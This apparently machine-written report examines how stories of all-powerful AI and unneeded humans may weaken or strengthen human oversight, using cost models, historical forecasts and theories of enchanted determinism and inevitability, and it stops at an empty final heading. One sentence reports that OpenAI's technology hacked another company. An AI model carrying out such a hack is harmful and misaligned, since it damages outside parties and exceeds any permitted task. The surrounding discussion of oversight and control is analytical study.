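# Stories of all-powerful AI and unneeded humans, and their effect on decisions about oversight

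## The two stories and the oversight decisions they might affect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what automated systems produce or do, and having the power to correct or stop them. For example, a doctor reads a note drafted by a program before it enters the patient's record, a bank decides which automated loan refusals staff must review, and a parliament passes a law on who must be able to switch a system off. Oversight takes time and money, so somebody has to judge how much is worth having, based on guesses about how often the system goes wrong, how likely a person is to notice, and how much damage a missed error does.

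People base those guesses partly on experience and partly on what they hear. Company heads, politicians, journalists and researchers talk a great deal about AI, and a good part of that talk is about machines that will soon solve any problem, or a time when nobody will need human judgement, rather than the programs people use now. Such talk may well make people check those programs less. It may also scare them into checking more, or they may ignore it and go by the error log. It is hard to find out which of these happens, because the talk, the technology and the cost of labour all change at once.

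### Omnipotence and irrelevance

An omnipotence story is an account in which AI can, or soon will, solve any problem or know any answer. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish" (reported in The News International's *Are we closer to a real-life ‘genie’ that grants any wish*).

An irrelevance story is one in which human judgement or work is, or soon will be, unnecessary because machines do it better. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, described one in an August 2026 essay to reject it. He wrote that he could not understand why people who expect AI to eliminate "most jobs and much of humanity's relevance" would rush to build it (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

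Either story can be told as a hope or as a threat. Altman's genie is a hope. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026, attributed much the same power to AI when he warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". The hope and the threat can also appear in the same week. Altman was speaking days after OpenAI's own technology had hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found the same pairing in longer texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction, writes that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will be able to destroy us, while the investor Marc Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem.

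The irrelevance story also has an optimistic version. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman predicted systems that would be better than executives at running a large company and better than leading scientists at research. "It will be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways," he said, referring to the chips that run AI models. He made the prediction in a speech about liberty, democracy and widespread human agency, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described a similar prospect as a "handover" of society that nobody should accept, Giella reports.

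The two stories often appear together, but either can be told without the other. NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish* (2026) reports that Altman added to his genie remark that users would still have to decide which problems to solve. In that version, the AI is all-powerful but people are still needed. Conversely, a claims clerk becomes superfluous as soon as a program does that one job a little better, even if the program can do nothing else. The stories undercut different reasons for checking. If the system can do anything, there are few mistakes to find. If human judgement is weaker than the system's, a human reviewer will miss the mistakes that exist or change a right answer to a wrong one. The threatening versions of the stories are instead a reason to check more, because they raise the stakes.

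A third idea, the inevitability claim, often appears alongside both stories. It holds that AI development will go ahead whatever anyone decides. A person can believe AI will become very powerful and still reject this claim. Wang, for example, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, but he calls the industry's talk of inevitability lazy thinking.

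### Imaginaries, hype, forecasts and beliefs

Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of the future that a whole society has taken up. The term comes from *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. It found that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", while the dominant vision in South Korea was "atoms for development". The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. They differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much of this the visions caused. But it does show that a vision of enormous technological power need not weaken oversight, since in the American case that vision supplied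 the argument for oversight.

In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that advances in science and technology make attainable. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers that use the concept, points out that the new wording extended it to companies, social movements and professional bodies, whereas the original had concentrated on nations.

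Under this definition, people must share the vision, institutions must back it, and somebody must act it out in public. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, the website of Jasanoff's own programme, distinguishes imaginaries from "media packages" because imaginaries are not defined by discourse alone and often come with the active use of state power and the management of dissent. A remark on a podcast therefore does not qualify. Hendriks and colleagues use Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" for a vision held by a small elite before it gains wider traction, and they warn that such a vision does not automatically become an imaginary. In their example, Swedish work on technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air won the backing of technical experts and some policymakers but failed to resonate with the wider society.

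Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, puts the AI companies on the imaginary side. He compared two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. He found that both writers say they are not prophets but make prophecies anyway, present AGI as the next step of history, concede risks while remaining optimistic overall, and imply that their own firms are indispensable. Rivals have reason to sound different, so Barkett attributes the similarity at least partly to the position the firms occupy. That is a fair inference about how companies perform a vision, but it doesn't establish that anyone else holds that vision, and Barkett notes that his method cannot show how audiences receive the essays.

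Taken strictly, the word "desirable" in the definition of an imaginary excludes the threatening version of either story, so Oldenburg and Papyshev have to stretch the concept when they apply it to predictions of extinction. "Story" is the safer word in general, and "imaginary" fits where there is evidence that a story is shared and has institutional backing.

Most people would first describe the omnipotence story as "hype". A post on the website of 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, describes hype as a mix of promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy, leadership and strong emotion. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) defines it as puffery that holds a place for the next big thing. The commentary *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that the word does more harm than good because it conflates technical and political questions. It also gives the sharpest definition: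 AI hype is a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. By that definition hype is always false, so calling the omnipotence story hype assumes that it is wrong and rules out asking how a true story would affect oversight.

A forecast has a date and can be proved wrong. In his Delhi speech, Altman forecast that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than human minds do. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) reports that he admitted he could be wrong. Nobody has a good measure of intellectual capacity, but his forecast has a deadline, unlike the promise of "any wish". Speakers freely mix forecasts with stories of omnipotence. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Amodei promised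 that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, in a 42-minute video for people who might buy Anthropic's shares. His promise is an omnipotence story with a date, used as a sales pitch. Sociologists would call it an "expectation", a picture of future capability that people build to attract attention and money. Hendriks and colleagues distinguish expectations from imaginaries, which are broader and less instrumental.

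A plain belief about capability, such as the belief that this program gets about three claims in a hundred wrong, is much narrower. It concerns one system and one task, and a week of sampling can test it. Reviewers act on beliefs like this, so a story about AI in general has to change such beliefs before it can affect any particular check. Many people can enjoy the talk of genies and still think the claims software is poor.

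### Three levels of decision

An oversight decision is a choice about whether people check an automated system's outputs or use, who does the checking, and how thoroughly. People make these choices at three levels, and evidence from one level has little bearing on the others.

At the lowest level, a reviewer checks one output. She can read the file behind the program's recommendation or click "approve" without reading it. Acting on the output is reliance, which is often sensible. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong output when a check could have revealed the error. Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

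At the organisational level, managers decide which cases get a second look from a person, how many cases each reviewer must clear an hour, and whether a junior employee may overrule the machine. The resulting arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, an output before it takes effect. The term applies whether the reviewer is a specialist with an afternoon to spend or a temp with twenty seconds. AI developers face similar choices about their own work. According to Giella, Altman has publicly agreed that companies like his should give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

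At the highest level, legislatures set duties for developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain mechanisms that can suspend or shut down a system in an emergency. At this level, the threatening stories accompany demands for more oversight. When Wang published his warning in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. She had already joined 40 other representatives in September in calling for international AI safety efforts, so her position should not be credited to the warning.

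Oversight can increase at one level and decrease at another. Suppose a frightened legislature requires human review of every automated decision, and a firm complies as cheaply as it can. Its reviewer has heard for years that the program is better than she is, so she approves everything. Measured by the number of laws, oversight would have increased, but the review would catch almost no errors.

### Four links

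The claim that stories weaken oversight is really a chain of four claims:

1. A story changes what people believe about AI systems.
2. Those beliefs change how hard individual reviewers check.
3. The beliefs of managers and legislators change how much checking they require.
4. Less checking changes outcomes.

The second and third links are separate routes from beliefs to the amount of checking that actually happens. The chain can therefore hold if one of them fails, but not if the first or last link fails.

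Writers on AI narratives tend to take the first link for granted. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, states without offering data that biased pictures of what AI can do distort collective decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude from three manifesto-like texts that AI narratives narrow the range of policies that look viable. Reading a manifesto can show what it recommends, such as halting development or removing regulation, but not whether it changed a decision by a legislator or a claims reviewer. Theorists have proposed ways the link might work, including what Campolo and Crawford call "enchanted determinism", talk that presents AI as both beyond explanation and reliably accurate.

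The second link is easier to study, since experimenters can change what people believe about a system without changing the system. The extreme case is the placebo effect of AI, in which people's expectations or behaviour change because they believe an AI is helping when none is. The third link is the hardest to observe, because there are few managers and legislators and they decide for many reasons at once.

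The last link can fail, though it looks obviously true. If reviewers were catching nothing, an organisation that removes them loses only the reassurance of listing them in its compliance report.

### When review pays

A hypothetical insurer uses a program to settle claims. Human review costs 5 pounds a case and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs 500 pounds. On average, review saves the error rate times 0.6 × 500 pounds per case, so it pays for itself when the error rate is above 5/(0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%.

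If the true rate is 3%, review saves 9 pounds a case, 4 more than it costs. Over 10,000 cases the program makes 300 errors and reviewers catch 180 of them, which saves 90,000 pounds and costs 50,000. If a manager comes to believe that the rate is 0.3%, she expects review to save only 90 pence a case and drops it, which leaves the insurer 40,000 pounds worse off. This is an example of the third link. She would make the same decision at any estimate below about 1.7%, but a story that moved her estimate from 3% to 2% would not change her decision. A story affects this kind of decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, however large or small the shift.

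The second link can do the damage even if the manager makes no mistake. If reviewers trust the program and look less closely, they may catch only 30% of errors. Review then saves 4.50 pounds a case, which is less than it costs, even at the true error rate of 3%. A manager with perfect information would then be right to scrap it, though she would do better to get her reviewers to read closely again.

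The problem is worse if she doesn't have perfect information and assumes that her reviewers report every error. Attentive reviewers report errors in 18 of every thousand cases, which is just enough to keep review going. Trusting reviewers report only 9 because they miss more errors, so she concludes that the program is wrong less than 1% of the time, which seems to justify their trust.

The two stories affect different parts of the calculation. The omnipotence story lowers a manager's estimate of the error rate, and the irrelevance story lowers her estimate of the share of errors people can catch. A threatening story raises the cost she assigns to an error. The table lists these effects alongside some changes that involve no story.

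| Situation | Error rate | Share caught | Cost of an error (pounds) | Review saves per case (pounds) | Review costs per case (pounds) | Does the manager keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures, attentive reviewers | 3% | 60% | 500 | 9.00 | 5 | Yes |
| Manager wrongly thinks errors are rare | 0.3% (believed) | 60% | 500 | 0.90 | 5 | No |
| Manager wrongly thinks people miss most errors | 3% | 10% (believed) | 500 | 1.50 | 5 | No |
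| Reviewers trust the program and look less | 3% | 30% | 500 | 4.50 | 5 | No |
| The program really is that good | 0.3% | 60% | 500 | 0.90 | 5 | No |
| Reviewers' pay doubles | 3% | 60% | 500 | 9.00 | 10 | No |
| Customers bear 300 pounds of each error | 3% | 60% | 200 | 3.60 | 5 | No |
| Manager thinks errors are rare but ruinous | 0.3% (believed) | 60% | 5,000 | 9.00 | 5 | Yes |

The manager drops review in six of the eight rows, and an outside observer couldn't tell those six apart. A story could have influenced the decision in three of them, but not in the fifth, sixth or seventh rows. In the fifth, the manager's belief is accurate, and keeping the reviewers would waste 4.10 pounds a case. In the sixth and seventh, she knows exactly how often the program fails and drops review to save money. A legislature has the most influence in the seventh row, because a law that made the insurer bear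 the full 500 pounds would bring review back without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

A fall in oversight is therefore not evidence by itself that a story caused it, and a firm's announcement that the machine outperforms its staff adds little. The firm may have cut oversight first to save money and used the story afterwards to justify the cut. Harvard Kennedy School describes imaginaries as ways to legitimate policy as well as goals of policy. A better test would need the error rate the manager assumed before she decided, the rate the firm had actually measured, and a comparison with firms that faced the same costs but held different beliefs.

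## Where the stories came from and how accurate they have been

For as long as there have been computers, people have predicted that machines would soon do everything. A manager who hears this prediction now could reasonably ask how the many earlier ones turned out.

### Electronic brains

Post-war newspapers called the first large computers "mechanical brains" and later "electronic brains". Atkinson's *The Robots Are Coming* quotes a 1953 article about "a horde of mechanical men" invading civilisation, and a 1955 warning in *Time* that the machines gave one man the computing ability of 25,000 trained mathematicians. *Time*'s figure was about calculation, where computers were far faster than people, but calling the machine a brain suggested that it could also do everything else a brain does.

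Historians disagree about who spread that idea. C. Dianne Martin (1993) studied opinion polls and newspaper articles and found that much of the American public in the 1950s and early 1960s saw computers as "smarter than people, unlimited, fast, mysterious, and frightening". She blamed journalists, and thought computer scientists had tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, argue that the scientists spread the myth too. They found roughly 1,800 articles on computing and related subjects, published from the 1950s to 1975 in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, and read about 200 closely. Researchers wrote in both magazines for a wider public of scientists and engineers.

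In these articles, writers often described machines in words borrowed from biology and psychology. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that "a normal human being is like the universal machine", meaning a computer that can carry out any procedure. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report about a robot with a sense of touch.

Writers also presented current failures as achievements to come. One 1964 contributor had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control the traffic in the busier parts of cities. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help find a cure for cancer, because cancer could be defined as "misinformation or an error in a feedback system". Amodei made a similar promise to investors in 2026.

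The magazines also published many sceptics. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a brain made of vacuum tubes would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore think such criticism helped the myth, because an argument that nobody can settle keeps attracting attention. A later chapter, *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023), compares AI to parapsychology, where believers and sceptics have kept each other engaged for decades. This is plausible, but the magazines show only that the myth and the criticism existed side by side. Showing that the myth needed its critics would require a comparison with a similar myth that nobody attacked.

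The myth also survived what historians call an "AI winter". Funders cut their support from 1974 onwards, and for about a decade many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in favour of "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". The need for funding may also explain why researchers keep making large promises. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK. They said that hype could harm their research by raising expectations they couldn't meet, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funds.

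Natale and Ballatore don't assess whether the myth was true, because even a false belief can have large effects. But whether it was true matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to check a machine.

### Forecasts with deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon said that "machines that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The two men had some grounds for confidence, because their Logic Theory Program had proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than the original.

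*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long article in *Fortune*, presented Simon's optimism alongside the views of other researchers. Marvin Minsky of MIT was also optimistic. Arthur Samuel, a consultant at IBM, was more cautious, although he had written a checkers program that consistently beat him.

Burck also described the fear that a computer's "neat, clean decisions" would tempt people to stop making important choices themselves, including moral and social ones. He thought this fear would be academic if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgements would then be superior too. That doesn't follow, because a machine that reasons better than its owner can still pursue the wrong goal or lack a fact that the owner knows.

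I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the most ambitious forecast. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Those activities include designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument combines the stories of all-powerful AI and unneeded humans, and it makes a good outcome depend on control.

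Good (1962) also noticed that people might defer to a machine for reasons unrelated to its ability. He wrote that a machine that made sensible suggestions and came in an "impressive status-acquiring" box would make an effective deus ex machina, the god who descends at the end of a play to solve everyone's problems.

The table compares several of these forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
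|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Businessmen may discuss problems with computers almost as they do with employees (Samuel) | 1964 | About 1984 | Possible since the early 2020s |
| Computers will be smarter than people in many ways (Minsky) | By 1964 | About 1994 | Too vague to score |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Had not happened by 2026 |
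| Somebody will probably build an ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1965 | 2000 | Nobody did |

The two forecasts about a particular ability came true decades late. The two about matching or surpassing people at everything had failed by their deadlines, and Simon's is still wrong more than forty years after its deadline. Minsky went further in 1967, when he said that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. These forecasts are all famous, some because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI researchers are wrong in general. They do show that experts with real early successes can still be wrong by decades.

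The sceptics made mistakes too. Ridenour's calculation was about vacuum tubes, which engineers soon replaced. Samuel's mistake matters more for oversight. He argued that a computer could do nothing until somebody had shown it how, so people would have to understand thinking better before they could build better machines, and their control over the machines would grow with that understanding. But modern systems learn from huge numbers of examples, and engineers have made them far more capable without gaining that kind of understanding, so better control is not guaranteed. As Barkett notes, even the developers are uncertain what their systems can do.

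### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists and employ them to read scans. Hospitals that followed his advice would have been short of radiologists, however well the software performed.

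Hinton's advice combined a forecast about machines with a conclusion about jobs. Software can beat a doctor at finding a tumour on a certain kind of scan, but a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with the patient's history, discusses it with other doctors and takes responsibility for the result. Software could replace radiologists only if it did all of this, or if someone reorganised the hospital so that the remaining tasks were unnecessary.

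Simon himself had seen that a capable machine need not make people redundant. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses Simon's 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. Langlois takes from it a principle of comparative advantage, that people and machines should each do what they are relatively best at.

For example, suppose a machine can read 60 scans or handle 20 difficult consultations in an hour, while a doctor can read 6 scans or handle 5 consultations. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to handle one consultation it could read 3 scans, while the doctor could read only 1.2. If the machine spends the hour on scans and the doctor spends it on consultations, they complete 60 scans and 5 consultations. If the machine handled the 5 consultations instead, it would have time for only 45 scans and the doctor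 could read 6, for a total of 51. The hospital gets more done by keeping the doctor on consultations, even though she is slower at them than the machine.

This works only while machine time is scarce. If the hospital can rent a second machine for less than the doctor's salary, it has no financial reason to keep her. The irrelevance story therefore depends on prices as well as on ability. Langlois expected that it would remain economical to build machines that are "idiots-savants", so machines would go on taking well-defined tasks while people kept those that require judgement in ambiguous situations. That expectation looks much weaker now that general-purpose chatbots draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions.

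### Ease and obsolescence

The radiologist forecast was good news for patients who wanted quick and accurate results, and bad news for anyone halfway through medical school. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, found this combination throughout the way people imagine AI. They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

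- People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, and fear that they will lose their identity in the process (immortality and inhumanity).
- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming redundant (ease and obsolescence).
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires, and fear that people will stop needing each other (gratification and alienation).
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn against them (dominance and uprising).

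Whether people get the hope or the fear depends on how much control they have over the machines. The irrelevance story corresponds to the hope of ease and the fear of obsolescence. The omnipotence story is spread across the other hopes and fears, especially immortality and uprising, since a machine that could defeat death or humanity would have to be extraordinarily powerful.

Many people know these stories. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked an online panel about the eight hopes and fears as part of a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Obsolescence was the most familiar (recognised by 55%), followed by ease (53%) and uprising (44%). More people thought ease was likely to come true (48%) than obsolescence (35%). The obsolescence statement combined over-reliance on machines with the replacement of people in jobs, relationships and socialising, so the answers don't show which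 part people had in mind.

Cave and Dihal argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI. Their collection of works shows what people have imagined, but it can't show that those ideas changed any decisions.

### The company essays

Company leaders now write at length about the same hopes. Barkett compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024 and about a thousand words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the following month and about ten times as long. He used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording presents some things as natural and leaves others out. He examined each essay separately, then looked for features they shared despite their different styles. This is how he identified the four rhetorical moves found in both, from disowning prophecy to implying that the firm is indispensable.

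Amodei writes that he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next. He sums up decades of research, investment and rivalry as "deep learning worked". Barkett calls this phrase passive. It is grammatically active, but he is right that it mentions nobody who made a choice. Altman also admits that AI will change jobs, but adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Neither essay discusses competitors or revenue, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

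Barkett argues that these moves support corporate authority. Few people outside AI firms can examine the systems, so the firms define what the technology means, and an essay addressed to all humanity makes them look like humanity's natural guardians. Unlike governments, which have to answer to voters for the futures they promote, companies mostly answer to investors. He therefore wants public forums in which AI firms have to appear as businesses with their own interests.

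Barkett answers the objection that Amodei is just hedging, as any careful writer would, by arguing that real hedging narrows the claims that follow it and that Amodei's doesn't. This is too harsh, because Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data, and his main guess is a roughly tenfold speed-up in biology. But he also says he is open to a far greater one, so the limits don't constrain his predictions very much.

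It is also unclear how far the pattern extends. Barkett has only two texts and no comparison, since he says no other firm is in quite the same position. In 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang each rejected part of this rhetoric, which suggests that company leaders have some choice about using it.

The predictions in the 2024 essays have not failed, mostly because it is too early to test them. Altman was writing about the next couple of decades. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. Altman's essay doesn't fully support the story that humans will become unneeded, since he expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think and did not fear that people would run out of things to do.

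### What AI can do in late 2026

Some recent results would have surprised most of the old sceptics. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best AI system at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had by then corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but those changes can't explain a gap that large.

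AI has also moved some way towards the first step of Good's argument, in which machines help to design better machines. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This is much less than an intelligence explosion, and people still supervise the work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading.

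AI has done less well at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. An agent can therefore complete all the technical work and still produce research that experts on the question won't accept. Two cases are very few, though, and companies have released stronger models since, so this doesn't set a lasting limit on what AI can do.

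### Which parts are true

Taken literally, the story of all-powerful AI is false and will remain so. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. People have no general method for this either, so his proof gives no reason to prefer a human reviewer. The more useful claim, that AI can solve any problem people can, is false today, as the rejected research shows. Whether it will become true soon is unproven. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that such AI is impossible. AI already matches or beats experts on some very hard problems, particularly where the answer is easy to verify.

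The irrelevance story is true of some tasks, such as multiplication, where nobody checks a calculator's answer by hand or should. It is false as a claim about human judgement in general. It is unproven as a forecast, because the outcome depends on costs and on who takes responsibility for a decision, as well as on what machines can do. The story is weakest where an answer is hard to verify. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the people who found the research inadequate were the ones who already knew the questions well.

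## Theories of how the stories change oversight

Theorists have described four ways that stories of all-powerful AI and unneeded humans could weaken oversight and one way they could strengthen it. Most of this work interprets texts and doesn't measure what people do.

### Accurate and inexplicable

The sociologist Max Weber thought modern people had given up magic because they believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, argue that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, only partly fits this description, because it is pure calculation but even experts struggle to explain why it works so well. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "still a kind of magic". People therefore talk about deep learning as both mysterious and reliably right. Unlike ordinary hype, this talk grows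 when the systems succeed, at least by their makers' own measures.

One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is the match in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves left Lee speechless, and a *Wired* reporter wrote of machines capable of "moments of genius". Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on an enormous scale after training on a huge collection of past games.

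In a higher-stakes example from 2018, two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photos on a dating site. They reported that it was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for paid judges recruited online. They concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford object that the study included only white faces, did not test a causal explanation, and compared the software with only one group of judges.

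As an argument about oversight, enchanted determinism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People hear that a system is more accurate than any human, so they expect few errors.
2. They hear that nobody can explain its answers, so they doubt that a reviewer could recognise an error.
3. They infer that its makers couldn't have foreseen the errors either.
4. Checking therefore looks pointless, and the makers escape the blame.

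Campolo and Crawford are mostly concerned with how the makers escape blame. The claim about reviewers extends their argument, and it describes a mistake, because a reviewer can be less accurate than a machine and still catch most of its errors. Suppose a program decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 30 wrong. A reviewer would get 10% wrong, but her errors are unrelated to the program's. If she works without seeing its answers, she will disagree with it on 27 of its 30 errors and on 97 of the 970 cases it got right. A careful second look at those 124 cases can find the 27 errors without anyone having to explain how the program works.

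A human reviewer's check fails if she makes the same errors as the program, but machines often make very different errors from people. Researchers altered a photo of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and image-recognition software then confidently labelled it a gibbon. A reviewer who could see both the photo and the label would notice the error at once.

The claim that mystery makes people check less is also doubtful. Many people who hear that nobody understands a machine would want more tests before a hospital used it, and a field of research now tries to explain how such systems reach their results. Campolo and Crawford reply that these explanations usually come after the fact, sometimes after the harm, and that researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. Their reply suggests that the mystery will last, but not that it makes people check less.

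A company can be held responsible for what its AI system does even if it can't explain the system's behaviour. Courts in many countries make the owner of a tiger pay for any harm the animal does, though he can't explain why it acts as it does. Whether a company can defend itself by saying it couldn't have known depends on the law.

### If nobody can stop it

According to the inevitability argument, regulating AI is a waste of effort because AI development will go ahead whatever anyone decides. Tow Center's *Traps of Ideology and Unexamined Positions*, a guide for people who write about technology, warns that this way of thinking removes human agency from both the making and the use of technology.

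Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, applies the same criticism to the claim that AI takes jobs. Managers cut those jobs because they expect to make more money that way. Rehak argues that treating AI as a force of nature benefits the companies that sell it, and also benefits employers when frightened workers accept low wages.

Even if AI development is inevitable, somebody still has to decide who may use AI, for what purposes, and who pays when it fails. Councils restrict building on flood plains because nobody can stop rivers from flooding. Similarly, a government that couldn't slow AI research could still require an insurer to review its automated refusals.

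A defender of the argument can repair it by adding competition. If a rival will build the system anyway, a company that holds back loses customers and prevents nothing. Every company reasons this way, so development goes ahead and their belief proves correct. In *Myth, Power, and Agency*, Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of this kind in military AI. They warn that states anxious for AI superiority may hand control of critical infrastructure to private companies.

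The repaired argument is a good reason for a single firm or country not to stop alone. It is also a standard reason for a rule that binds everyone, since a company that wants to slow down can do so safely if its rivals must too. Enforcing such a rule across borders is very hard, but that is a much narrower problem than all regulation being futile.

### How a false belief can become true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that makes people act in a way that makes it true. Since the 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied a similar effect in technology. Promises about a technology attract money and staff, and once funders have accepted a promise, engineers come under pressure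 to deliver it.

Expecting AI to make human reviewers unnecessary could help make them so. Managers who expect this would spend their money on AI and give reviewers less training and time. The reviewers would then miss more errors, until their reviews were no longer useful.

For the insurer described earlier in the report, review costs 5 pounds a case and saves 9. The manager plans to phase out her reviewers, so she halves the time they spend on each case and stops training new ones. Review now costs 2.50 pounds, but if the reviewers catch only 15% of the errors instead of 60%, it saves just 2.25. The insurer then loses 25 pence a case on review instead of gaining 4 pounds, although the program hasn't improved. The manager was wrong at first to think the reviewers weren't worth keeping, but because of her cuts, her records now support that view.

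This mechanism can work even if reviewers don't believe the story. A reviewer who distrusts the program will still miss errors if she has no time to open the file.

Expectations can also defeat themselves. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the AI winters to researchers who promised too much and disappointed their funders. Funding fell sharply in the United States after the ALPAC report of 1966 and in Britain after the Lighthill report of 1973, both of which contrasted enthusiasm with poor results. Hospitals also kept training radiologists after Hinton told them to stop. A prediction that human reviewers will be unneeded can fulfil itself only if managers act on it long enough to ruin human review.

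The damage may still outlast the enthusiasm, because a firm can cancel a software contract much faster than it can train an experienced reviewer. And disappointment doesn't always set in. Marijn Hoijtink, writing in Csernatoni and colleagues, argues that armed forces experimenting with new technology accept failure as a necessary step towards progress, so they can answer any criticism by pointing to the lessons learned. A firm that treated every missed error as a lesson for the next version could likewise carry on for years.

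### Distraction and criti-hype

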